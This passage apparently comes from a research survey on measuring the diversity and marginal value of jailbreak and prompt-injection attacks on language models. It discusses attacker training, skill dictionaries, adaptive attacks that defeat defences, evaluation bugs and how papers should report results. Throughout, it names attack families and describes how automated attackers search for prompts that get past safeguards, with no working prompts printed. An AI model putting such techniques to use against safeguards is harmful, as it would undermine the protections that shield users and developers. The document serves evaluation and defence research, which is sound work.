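The two plain questions are 0.9 apart despite using the same strategy, while the plain question and the story about bread are only 0.1 apart despite using different ones. An attack that sent every request unchanged could therefore score high on diversity if the requests were varied. If we delete the first two numbers from each embedding, the distances become 0 and 1, and the ranking reverses. Real embeddings don't separate subject and manner this neatly, but Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *CoFiBreak* that pairs of prompts with different harmful aims inflate the score with real embeddings too.

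One remedy is to remove the subject from each prompt's embedding before measuring diversity. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues did this at OpenAI while training a language model to write attacks, as described in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They embedded a simple example of each attack goal and found the directions that these examples span. They then removed the part of every prompt's embedding that lay along those directions, much like deleting the first two numbers above, and called the diversity of the remainder style diversity.

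The table shows four of the attackers they tested against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded mainly for success | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Also rewarded for overall difference from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Also rewarded for difference in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The untrained attacker had the most diverse prompts by both measures, but almost none of them worked. A diversity score that includes failed prompts can therefore be high for an attack that reveals nothing. Each of the last two attackers scored higher than the other on the measure that its own training rewarded. Those differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, and each attacker had only three runs.

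An attacker can also raise its diversity score without finding new strategies. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text to a prompt easily increased diversity, so they penalised long prompts. They also tested an earlier method that rewards novelty. It scored higher on diversity than the attacker trained mainly for success, but its prompts looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". They concluded that researchers have no agreed measure of diversity.

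Subtracting the subject can also remove too much, because it removes any way of asking that the examples of the goals share. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) makes the more general objection that distance between embeddings need not produce variety in either attack style or risk category.

*RedTopic* (2025) treats variety of harmful topics as a goal in itself and measures it with embeddings made to represent the topic of a prompt and its reply. It reports that existing methods with higher success rates tended to cover less varied topics. A developer needs topic variety to learn which harms a model will assist with, but needs to hold the topic fixed to learn how many ways there are past its safeguards.

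### Attack Diversity Retention

Comparing only prompts written for the same request holds the topic fixed without any subtraction. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* uses this approach to find out whether an attacker narrows its methods as it learns. Its measure, Attack Diversity Retention or ADR, compares the attacker with its own state before training:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0).

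Here d_b(u) is the mean pairwise cosine distance among the prompts for harmful behaviour b after u training updates, and both sums run over the same behaviours. A value of 1 means the attacker has kept all its initial variety. The attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 behaviours, which gives up to 28 pairs per behaviour.

In the first of three runs, ADR rose to 1.41 after one update, then fell to 0.98 after nine updates and 0.64 after 24. During this decline, it briefly recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18. The study also tracked success, because an attacker that broke down and kept repeating a useless sentence would lose diversity too. It counted a run as showing reduced diversity only if the whole 95% interval for ADR was below 0.75 and the attacker had become more successful. All three runs met these conditions in the final check.

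The table shows the runs after 24 updates. Success is measured against the original defender, which received no training against these attacks.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ADR among prompts of similar length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mean prompt length, relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Success on the first attempt, start and end | 4%, 73% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 81% |
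| Success within eight attempts, start and end | 15%, 100% | 23%, 100% | 19%, 100% |
| Share of successes from the hypothetical-framing type | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Prompt length explains part of the fall in ADR. Even before training, the embeddings of longer prompts were closer together than those of shorter ones, and the attackers learned to write longer prompts. Comparing prompts of similar length raised ADR by 0.07 to 0.09. That correction is rough, because almost all the later pairs in runs 1 and 3 fell into the longest length group, which had no upper limit. Run 2 is better evidence that length wasn't the main cause, since its prompts got only 16% longer and its ADR fell the most.

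ADR also misses some differences in strategy. Runs 1 and 3 ended with nearly the same ADR, but a program that assigned each successful prompt to one of seven types put 79% of run 1's successes in one type and only 32% of run 3's. One possible reason is that ADR compares prompts for the same behaviour. An attacker that used one strategy per behaviour, but varied it between behaviours, could have a low ADR and a broad mix of types. The program used the same encoder as ADR, so its labels are not an independent check.

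The attackers also broke more behaviours on this model as their prompts became more alike. In run 1, eight attempts per behaviour broke about four of the 26 behaviours before training and all 26 afterwards. The lower diversity might become a problem later, if a developer trained a defence on these prompts and someone then attacked it with a strategy that the attacker had dropped.

### Unseen harm categories

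None of these scores compares an attack with earlier ones. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) proposed counting only successful attacks that fall into a previously unseen category of harm. The researchers tested this on Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of online comments. They took comments labeled for five categories, such as threats and insults, and held out one category at a time. Each method then had to turn 25 comments from outside that category into toxic comments within it that the service failed to flag.

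The table shows three of the methods with attacks on people's identity held out.

| Method | Fooled the classifier | In the unseen category | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, which swaps in synonyms | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Polyjuice, which makes controlled edits with a language model | 43.6% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Discover-Adapt, which picks a kind of toxicity, then rewrites the comment to fit | 21.6% | 26.0% | 5.0% |

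Discover-Adapt met both conditions 5% of the time, the best result for any method that worked by prompting a language model. If success and category were independent, it would have met both 5.6% of the time, so the low combined rate gives no sign that the classifier was especially good at catching unfamiliar harms.

A language model assigned each comment to a category. On balanced samples of human-labelled comments, it was right 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the category. Its error rate of 14% to 24% was several times larger than the 5% result. The researchers also knew the held-out categories in advance, so the experiment only simulated the discovery of new harms.

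This measure gives credit for new kinds of harmful content, whatever method produced them. An attack that used a completely new mechanism to get familiar insults past the classifier would get no credit. To detect a new mechanism, a tester needs a description of the mechanisms in earlier attacks.

### Describing attacks by their parts

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model processes, into components. These include how the attack escapes its original context, what kind of extra privilege it gains, what it aims to do and how it returns results. Two attacks with the same components count as the same technique, even if they share no wording. Embedding distance could miss this match, because a paraphrase changes the words but not the components.

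Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to jailbreaks in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR. They hypothesize that new jailbreaks are largely combinations of skills from older ones. A skill is a single manipulation with a short description, such as hiding a request in a fictional context. This way of judging novelty doesn't rely on what authors say about their own attacks, unlike the count of new attacks across 932 papers.

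The method first extracts skills from papers on attacks and compresses them into a smaller dictionary. It then tries to reconstruct attacks from later papers by combining only a few dictionary entries. Any part of an attack that the combination can't reproduce may be new. The dictionary must exclude the later papers, because skills extracted from them would make their attacks easy to reconstruct. Song and colleagues, who use the dictionary to label attacks, report that it has 397 entries.

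In the standard mathematical form of this problem, x is the embedding of the new item and s₁ to s_K are the embeddings of the dictionary entries. The program looks for weights a₁ to a_K that make

‖x − Σ aₖsₖ‖² + λ Σ |aₖ|

as small as possible. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second charges for the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero, and λ sets the price. With a low λ, the program can use many entries and reach a small error. With a high λ, it must make do with a few, and the error grows. An error therefore means little unless the researchers also state how many entries they allowed.

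### What a small reconstruction error proves

Suppose a dictionary contains the entries (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a new attack has the embedding (3, 4, 1). Ignoring the penalty on weights, the best combination is three times the first entry plus four times the second, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 1). The remainder's squared length is 1, compared with 26 for the whole attack, so the dictionary explains 96% of the attack by this measure. But if the third number represents the one ingredient that makes the model comply, the dictionary doesn't capture it at all. The error depends on how large each component is in the embedding, which may not reflect its effect on the model.

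If the language model that describes the attack leaves out the new part, the attack's embedding becomes (3, 4, 0) and the error is zero. This is a real risk because a language model is likely to describe an unfamiliar trick in familiar terms. A description may also list an attack's skills but omit their order or exact wording, either of which could determine whether the attack works.

Separating the papers by date doesn't fully solve this problem. A language model that extracts skills from the earlier papers may have been trained on text about the later attacks, and could describe old skills in terms that fit the new attacks. If a language model also judges whether two skills match, the results depend on how strict it is. A lenient judge will find precedents for almost everything, while a strict one will count small variations as new skills.

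A large dictionary may also reconstruct almost any prompt fairly well. Researchers can check this by applying the same dictionary, with the same limit on entries, to harmless prompts of similar length and style. If the error is just as small for those prompts, a small error for jailbreaks is weak evidence about where jailbreaks come from.

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't make an attack redundant. A dictionary of 397 skills allows about 10.3 million sets of three, and no developer has tested a model against more than a tiny fraction of them. Suppose one skill alone breaks requests 1 and 2, another alone breaks requests 2 and 3, and the two together break requests 1 to 8. The combination has zero reconstruction error because it contains no new skill, but its marginal gain over the two separate attacks is five requests.

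*Adversarial Déjà Vu* and *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* both describe attacks as combinations of known parts, but new combinations can still be worth testing. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* recommends untried combinations as hypotheses to test, and cites an attack in which stacking several versions of one component worked better than using one. A small error in reconstructing an attack from known parts is therefore better evidence that the attack is built from those parts than that it would add little to a test.

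### Training a defence on known manipulations

If later jailbreaks reuse old skills, a model that learns to recognise those skills should resist attacks it has never seen. Dabas and colleagues built their dictionary with this use in mind. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, tested a similar idea with a much shorter list. They analysed 13 jailbreak techniques and found 21 basic manipulations, such as replacing words or translating the text. They then trained models to look for these manipulations in a prompt, infer the prompt's real purpose and respond safely.

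A second stage of training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The full method added a bonus for naming manipulations outside the list of 21, and another language model was used to identify which ones were new. The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B, rounded to whole percentages. Pu and colleagues classified the first two attacks as covered by the list and the other four as outside it.

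| Attack | No defence | Trained on the list | With ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (covered) | 94% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| CodeAttack (covered) | 79% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| FunctionAttack | 88% | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| FlipAttack | 94% | 33% | 22% | 6% |
| SeqAR | 93% | 28% | 16% | 4% |
| QueryAttack | 91% | 25% | 13% | 4% |

Training on the list alone made the four other attacks much less effective, which supports the view that later jailbreaks share something with earlier ones. But those attacks still succeeded 13% to 33% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% for the two covered attacks. The gap could come from new manipulations or from new combinations of old ones, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

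On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, the model's refusal rate fell from 15% without the defence to 8% with the full method, so a general rise in refusals is unlikely to explain the results.

The line between covered and uncovered attacks is less clear than the table suggests. Pu and colleagues say the four uncovered attacks were published in 2025, but they cite a 2024 preprint of FlipAttack. They also note that one manipulation in FunctionAttack resembles manipulations in ReNeLLM and CodeAttack. FunctionAttack had the lowest success rate of the four after training on the list, as one would expect if the resemblance helped the model resist it.

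The choice of skills also mattered. In another experiment, Pu and colleagues trained the model on manipulations from only two or three of five attacks and tested it on the other attacks. Manipulations from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack protected the model well against those, while manipulations from PAIR and FlipAttack gave less protection. Adding entries to the dictionary therefore may not improve the defence if they resemble nothing in future attacks.

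All these tests used existing jailbreaks, none designed against this defence. An adaptive attacker could search for the combinations the model handles worst, and success rates might then be much higher.

Researchers could test the value of reconstruction error more directly by running the earlier and later attacks on the same requests and models, with the same number of attempts. They would then compare each later attack's error with its marginal gain over the earlier ones. If attacks with small errors rarely broke additional requests, a tester could use the error to decide which attacks to skip. If they often did, the error would still help trace where an attack came from, but a small error would be a poor reason to skip the attack.

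## Which attacks a paper should report

Whether a new attack merits its own paper is a separate question from which attacks researchers should run against a defence they propose, and which results they should report. A slightly better version of an old search may teach readers nothing about why models fail, and so not merit a paper, but it is still the right attack to use against a defence if it is the strongest attack available.

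### When a new attack merits a paper

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a blog post by Javier Rando that the ICLR conference listed among its posters, argues that most new jailbreak papers no longer help anyone understand how language models fail. Rando compares the field to a contest for the highest score. The typical paper he describes makes a small change to a method that already works on a model and reports a 5% higher success rate. His most common example is a new fictional scene for a role-play jailbreak.

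Rando asks authors to consider whether they have found a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit a known one. He favours papers that break a system whose developers claim it is robust, or that examine new threat models, such as attacks on agents. He sees little value in a small change that revives a patched jailbreak, or in a new encoding, since researchers already know that encodings work.

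He compares this with buffer overflows, a software flaw that lets an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. After the first well-known paper on exploiting the flaw, the influential papers found fundamentally different ways to exploit it, or ways to defend against it. Security researchers did not write hundreds more papers about the same technique.

The comparison is imperfect because one working exploit proves that a program has the flaw, so a second of the same kind adds little, whereas robust accuracy is an estimate that can be far too high if the tester's attack is weak. A familiar kind of attack with a better search can therefore correct the estimate. Rando also observes that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors. That may show that the successors weren't worth a paper, but testers may also be overestimating robustness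 by relying on an old attack.

Rando added some replies from colleagues to his post. One was that authors are poor judges of their own work's importance and tend to believe that theirs is the paper worth writing, so reviewers should help judge it. Rando accepts this and suggests consulting outsiders while a project is still an idea. Another was that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but thinks the same people could achieve more on more promising problems. Neither side offers data on whether they could.

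The best case for publishing a stronger attack of a known type comes from image classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences using only known techniques. Most of their attacks were close to ordinary gradient descent with a better-chosen loss. The results taught readers little about new types of attack but showed that 13 claims of robustness were too high. Such corrections also affect later papers. Carlini and colleagues advise that if a defence reported 99% accuracy and a later attack cut it to 80%, later comparisons against that defence should use 80%.

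Rando's criteria allow such work, since he wants papers to break systems that are supposed to be robust. The difficult cases are attacks that use a familiar method, and for these it helps to ask which claim the attack refutes. A developer who patches one jailbreak has usually claimed nothing about its variants, so a variant that works refutes nothing. But if a team claims robustness to every change within a limit, any attack that succeeds within that limit is worth reporting, however old the method.

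*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026), the paper that introduced A-MESS, instead proposes judging an attack by how much it improves safety when developers use it to build a defence. The two tests can give different results for role-play, which Rando treats as exhausted, whereas the A-MESS team found that role-play examples produced one of the best defences on Llama-3-8B. This finding doesn't show that another role-play jailbreak merits a paper, because the existing ones may make equally good examples.

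An attack can also be worth reporting if its success rate is low or was never measured. One verified example is enough to show that a kind of failure exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that people often attack a model to show this rather than to measure how common the failure is.

### What the 2019 guidelines ask for

Carlini and colleagues recommend that defence papers report a varied set of attacks, especially if the developers trained the defence on one kind of attack. The set should include at least one attack that uses no gradient and one that uses only the model's final label. Authors should also try adversarial examples made for a similar model, because these can still work when a defence hides its own gradient.

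Carlini and colleagues ask authors to name every attack they ran and give its settings, but don't require them to print every result in full. They prefer a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, to a huge table of similar, unadapted ones. If two attacks are very similar and give similar results, authors can leave out the details of one and use the space to explain how they ran the other. Carlini and colleagues don't explain how to measure similarity. Their example of a near-identical pair is BIM and PGD, whose similarity is easy to recognise from the algorithms, but it may be harder to recognise in two jailbreaks from the same family.

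The guidelines also recommend combining the attacks by taking the worst result on each input before averaging across inputs. This matters when two defences do well against different attacks, as in this hypothetical example.

| Defence | Accuracy under X | Accuracy under Y | Accuracy under the worse of X and Y on each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| Q | 50% | 50% | 10% |

P looks better under X and Q looks better under Y, so the separate results don't show which is more robust. The last column shows this, at least for these two attacks. Q does badly there because X and Y break mostly different inputs.

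Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their checklist as a form to fill in. They expect that some useless defences would pass every item, and they note that some of the strongest known defences fail at least one.

### Five attacks and one bug

SABRE, a defence that filters images before classification, shows how a list of attacks can make a weak evaluation look thorough. The SABRE paper reported that on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the defence cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11%. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper for 2024.

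In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0% by correcting one line of the defense's evaluation code. The code had replaced the filter's gradient with a rough substitute meant for components that have no usable gradient. SABRE's filter did have a usable gradient, so gradient-based attacks were following a less accurate gradient than they could have.

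Carlini criticised SABRE for listing several nearly identical attacks instead of testing a strong adaptive one. Its authors replied that they had used five distinct types: FGSM, PGD, a version of PGD for randomised defences, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and AutoAttack. The first four all follow the gradient, so a single bug could make all four fail. AutoAttack normally includes Square Attack, which needs no gradient. However, Carlini listed the lack of any gradient-free attack as a flaw, and the authors answered that such attacks were outside their threat model. They may have run AutoAttack without Square Attack, so the case doesn't show that the full version would have missed the problem.

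The authors also said that by "adaptive attack" they had meant choosing the best of several attacks for each input. The 2019 guidelines recommend this per-input reporting, but it doesn't make any of the attacks adaptive. If every attack in the set searches with the same misleading gradient, taking the best result on each input can't fix the search.

The published results already contained signs that the attacks were weak. A PGD attack with 100 steps left higher robust accuracy than a single-step attack. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.40% under seven steps of PGD. The authors explained that the filter also removes noise from ordinary recordings and filters more strongly when it detects more noise. In another test, SABRE kept an accuracy of about 92.66% at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which is large enough to turn any picture plain grey. The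 authors replied that a successful perturbation may exist without any given attack finding it. That is true, but it means the 92.66% measured the attacks' failure to find such perturbations.

Three revised versions of SABRE's code followed. Carlini broke each with another one-line change, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, 0% and 4%, although he had to train the first model himself. Adding another standard gradient attack to the original table would probably not have changed its conclusion. Comparing the table's results input by input would have been more useful, because it would have shown images that the one-step attack broke and the 100-step attack did not.

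### Why a varied set cannot replace an adaptive attack

The 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied were better tested than SABRE. Almost all of the defences' authors had tried some form of adaptive attack, a practice that was rare in 2017. But many had reused an attack that broke a different defence, without changing it to suit the new one.

Tramèr and colleagues began each case by reading the paper and the code for reasons the defence might fail. They then chose a loss that a search could optimise, ran the attack, and revised both the loss and the attack when it failed. They sorted what worked into six themes, such as attacking the whole defence at once, concentrating on the component that matters most, and making sure that a higher loss means a more successful attack. The most common theme in their summary applied to seven of the 13 defences and the least common to three. No single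 strategy would have broken all 13, and a tester would have had to study each defence to know which one to use.

The attacks in a fixed set were developed against older defences, so their variety helps if a new defence fails in the same way as an older one. But a new defence can also interfere with every attack in the set, intentionally or not, and no measure of overlap among those attacks would reveal this.

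It now looks possible to automate adaptive attacks, at least those that adapt by trial and error, although *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences with automated procedures that repeatedly revise the planted instructions based on the defended system's responses. For each defence, it compared the most successful of these procedures with the most successful fixed template. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed templates and 41.8% for the adaptive procedures. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed templates failed up to 50% of the time against the adaptive procedures.

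Part of that gap could arise because the study's fixed attack was only the best single template for each defence. The union of all the templates might have come closer to the adaptive result. Still, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also found that fixed sets of attacks gave misleading results for language model defences.

A varied set of attacks remains useful as a first test because it can refute a claim of robustness with little effort, though passing the test is only weak evidence for the claim. Average marginal gain is also a poor way to rank adaptive attacks. An attack built for one defence may succeed on every input there but not apply to other defences, so averaging over many models would make it look worthless.

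### Noise in comparisons of jailbreaks

For language models, even a well-chosen set of attacks can produce unreliable comparisons. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, attribute this unreliability to the choice of requests, the code, the attack budget and the judge. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Some papers use as few as 40 requests.

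Details of the code can matter as much as the choice of attack. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable setups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. If a paper tests its new attack with one setup and copies an old attack's result from a different setup, the difference in setup alone could change the success rate by more than most new attacks improve it.

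Budgets cause a similar problem. Papers often run GCG with its default number of steps, which makes it look slow and compute-intensive, although it can reach high success rates with far fewer steps. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate before comparing two attacks.

They also compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies. The attack success rates measured by the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found even larger differences. Of their eight attacks, a jailbreak based on persuasion had the highest average success rate, 52.7%, when a language model judged how specific and convincing the replies were. Its rate was only 6.7% under a classifier trained on human preferences. The choice of judge could therefore change the gains shown in an outcome table, even if the replies are the same.

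The requests should also be checked for harmfulness, because a jailbreak adds nothing by being the first to get a model to answer a harmless request. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier study. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten and would not violate it for two.

Beyer and colleagues found that R2D2, a defence trained against GCG, also held up fairly well against AutoDAN, but PAIR could still break it. GCG and AutoDAN both search for prompts that make the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase, whereas PAIR depends less on that phrase. A paper that reported only GCG and AutoDAN would have missed this weakness despite using two attacks.

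In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) object to competing for high success rates on proprietary models, since other researchers often can't reproduce those results. They prefer open models and narrower questions, with a separate result for each kind of harm. For example, some benchmarks count copying a copyrighted text as a failure. A model whose developers never tried to prevent copying may fail that test without any attack, so including the test in an overall score confuses a design choice with a lack of robustness.

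Schwinn and colleagues also explain why removing the perturbation limit, a useful check on image attacks, doesn't work for automated jailbreaks. These attacks usually have no limit to begin with, and they still often failed when Schwinn and colleagues wrote. Repeated failures may therefore reflect a robust model or a weak set of attacks, and testers can't use this check to determine which.

### Short lists and long ones

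The main argument for a compact set of attacks is that running attacks takes a lot of compute. With its default settings, GCG makes 256,000 forward passes for each request, or 25.6 million for 100 requests. PAIR needs up to 60 replies from the target model for each request, and as many from the model that writes the prompts. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that these compute demands are a reasonable excuse for small tests, and that 50 requests can be enough when the effect is large. Compact sets can also work well. On images, Scionis and colleagues came close to the best known results with sets of only two to four different attacks.

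A short table is also easier to read, and less likely to impress readers by length alone, as SABRE's list may have done.

The argument for keeping more attacks is that nobody can reliably tell which ones are redundant. Puccetti and colleagues warned that almost any cut to the set of attacks based on similar perturbations could compromise a test. Similar prompts, shared categories and similar effects inside the model are also uncertain signs of redundancy. If a tester drops an attack that was not redundant, the paper will not show the mistake.

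Authors can resolve much of this dispute by deciding separately which attacks to run and which to print. They can run a broad set, print the few attacks that determine the result, and publish the full outcome table as a data file. Maple and colleagues similarly argue that authors who report the best setting of a single attack have usually run several settings to find it, so reporting the rest takes little extra work. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers often can't correct an unfair comparison afterwards unless somebody kept detailed records.

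A team without the compute to measure how much attacks overlap has to rely on overlap that others have measured, preferably on a similar model, and should say so. In AutoAttack, FAB-T added almost nothing beside APGD-T on ordinary robust models, but a team that left out Square Attack for the same reason would have badly overestimated the robustness of k-winners-take-all. Dropping one of two attacks that search in the same way is probably safer than dropping the only attack that searches differently.

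### A sample results table

The hypothetical table below reports results for three new jailbreaks, K, L and M, on one defended model with 200 harmful requests. The pool is five published jailbreaks that together break 90 of the requests. "Newly broken" is the new attack's marginal gain over the pool. The next column subtracts the gain from restarting the old attacks with the same compute as the new one.

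| Attack | Success rate | Newly broken | Gain over restarts | Type | Method | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 48% | 14 | 1 | Fictional scene | Rewrites after each reply | All five |
| K | 48% | 40 | 31 | Fictional scene | Rewrites after each reply | Three, with no fictional scenes |
| L | 9% | 11 | 9 | Encoding | One prompt, no search | All five |
| M | 30% | 0 | −3 | Persuasion | Random variants | All five |

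K has the highest success rate, but against the full pool it breaks 14 new requests, only one more than restarts of the old attacks do. L has the lowest success rate but adds the most over restarts, breaking 11 new requests to their two. If the requests broken by the new attack and by the restarts don't overlap, a split at least this favourable to the new attack would occur by chance about 1% of the time for L and half the time for K. M breaks no new requests, so a defence paper could leave it out of the printed table and keep it in the data file.

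The counts in the table assume that people checked every newly broken request by hand. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed replies will pass at least one of 50 failed replies to the same request about 39.5% of the time. The pool in this example leaves 110 requests unbroken, so with such a judge, an attack that never worked could appear to break about 43 of them, far more than K or L does. Newly broken requests are usually few, so checking them takes much less time than checking every success.

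Only some of these columns follow from long-standing guidance.

| Column | Closest existing advice | What the column adds |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Carlini and colleagues ask for results from the attacks that matter | Nothing |
| Newly broken | Carlini and colleagues ask for the best result on each input, and Nguyen and colleagues ask which requests an attack adds to the unchanged wording | A comparison with other attacks |
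| Gain over restarts | Chouldechova and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues, ask for repeated sampling of the unchanged request | Restarts of old attacks |
| Type | Carlini and colleagues ask for varied attacks | A label that readers can check |
| Method | Carlini and colleagues ask for a description and all settings | A separation from type |
| Pool | Maple and colleagues ask for every tested setting of an attack | A list of the other attacks |

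The 2019 guidelines cover the success rate and most of what belongs under method. The other columns extend proposals mostly from 2025 and 2026. No column records whether anyone adapted the attack to the defence, which is essential under the guidelines, so a defence paper would need a further column.

### Choosing a favourable pool or score

The two rows for K show how easily authors could exaggerate a gain. Removing the two old jailbreaks that also use a fictional scene raises K's gain over restarts from 1 to 31, although K and the model are the same. Authors could do this unintentionally if they failed to get those two attacks running.

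Scores that summarise variety are open to the same problem. Maple and colleagues propose the Variant Sensitivity Measure, VSM, to show whether an attack's best setting is typical:

VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate.

The VSM is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if only one works. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, the best of 36 settings succeeded on 81% of requests and the average was 15.94%, so the VSM is 0.80. But the same attack can look fragile or dependable depending on which settings a paper lists. These settings differ in how many letters the encoding changes, and the six that change none did far better than the other 30. If the paper had listed only those six, the average would have been 65.7% and the VSM 0.19. The best result would still have been 81%, and the union would have fallen only from 100% to 95%.

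This is a good reason to distrust a diversity score reported alone, but the ordinary success rate has the same weakness. Authors choose the judge, the number of replies, the best setting and which version of a rival attack to run. A named pool makes at least one of those choices visible, so reviewers can ask why a well-known attack is missing, which they can't do if a paper gives only a success rate.

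Authors can also fix the pool before they run the new attack, or use one that another group maintains. But a shared pool goes out of date, and attack developers may design attacks to fill its gaps. Publishing the outcome for every request is a better safeguard, because readers can add or remove attacks that were run on the same requests and recalculate the gain.

### Rare but severe failures

Counting newly broken requests gives each one the same weight. If K's single extra request led to instructions that could kill many people and L's nine led to insulting jokes, L would still rank higher in the table. The success rate and the union have the same problem, but it is worse for marginal gains, which are often so small that one request makes a difference.

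A weighted count would help only if people agreed on the weights. K would rank slightly ahead of L if a severe failure had a weight of 10, but behind it if the weight were 5, so authors could choose the weight in their own favour. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting severity separately from compliance, and warn that readers can't see what each part contributes to a single combined figure. In the sample table, that would mean adding a column for severe failures, using a definition the testers chose before seeing the results.

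Some severe failures are so rare that the test may miss them. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who draws 50 replies has only about a 5% chance of seeing it. An empty column also doesn't prove that an attack adds nothing. M broke none of the 110 requests that the pool had left unbroken. If those requests are a random sample of the ones that such a pool misses, M could still break up to about 2.7% of such requests, at 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable for rude jokes, but it is too high for the worst harms.

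For these harms, even one confirmed failure is worth reporting, whatever the attack's average gain. It is an existence proof of the kind Chouldechova and colleagues describe, and the developer needs to know about it even if the model handles every other request safely. The paper can identify the category of harm and the type of attack without printing the prompt or the reply.

### What venues and benchmarks require

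USENIX, which runs a major computer security conference, requires machine learning papers to be relevant to the wider field of systems security and rejects papers outside that scope without full review. This requirement is different from Rando's demand for a new vulnerability.

For its 2026 security conference, USENIX makes acceptance conditional on checking that a paper's research artifacts, such as code and data, are available. Authors must share them openly or explain why they have not. The rule does not set a standard for how varied the attacks must be. MLCommons guarantees that its benchmark contains at least one attack from each of eight categories, but this guarantee does not cover what a paper on a new attack has to report.

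Other researchers could still produce most of the sample table from shared artifacts. If these include the result for every request, researchers can count how many requests an attack breaks that any other attack with results on the same test does not. They would have to repeat all the runs first if the artifacts include only the code.
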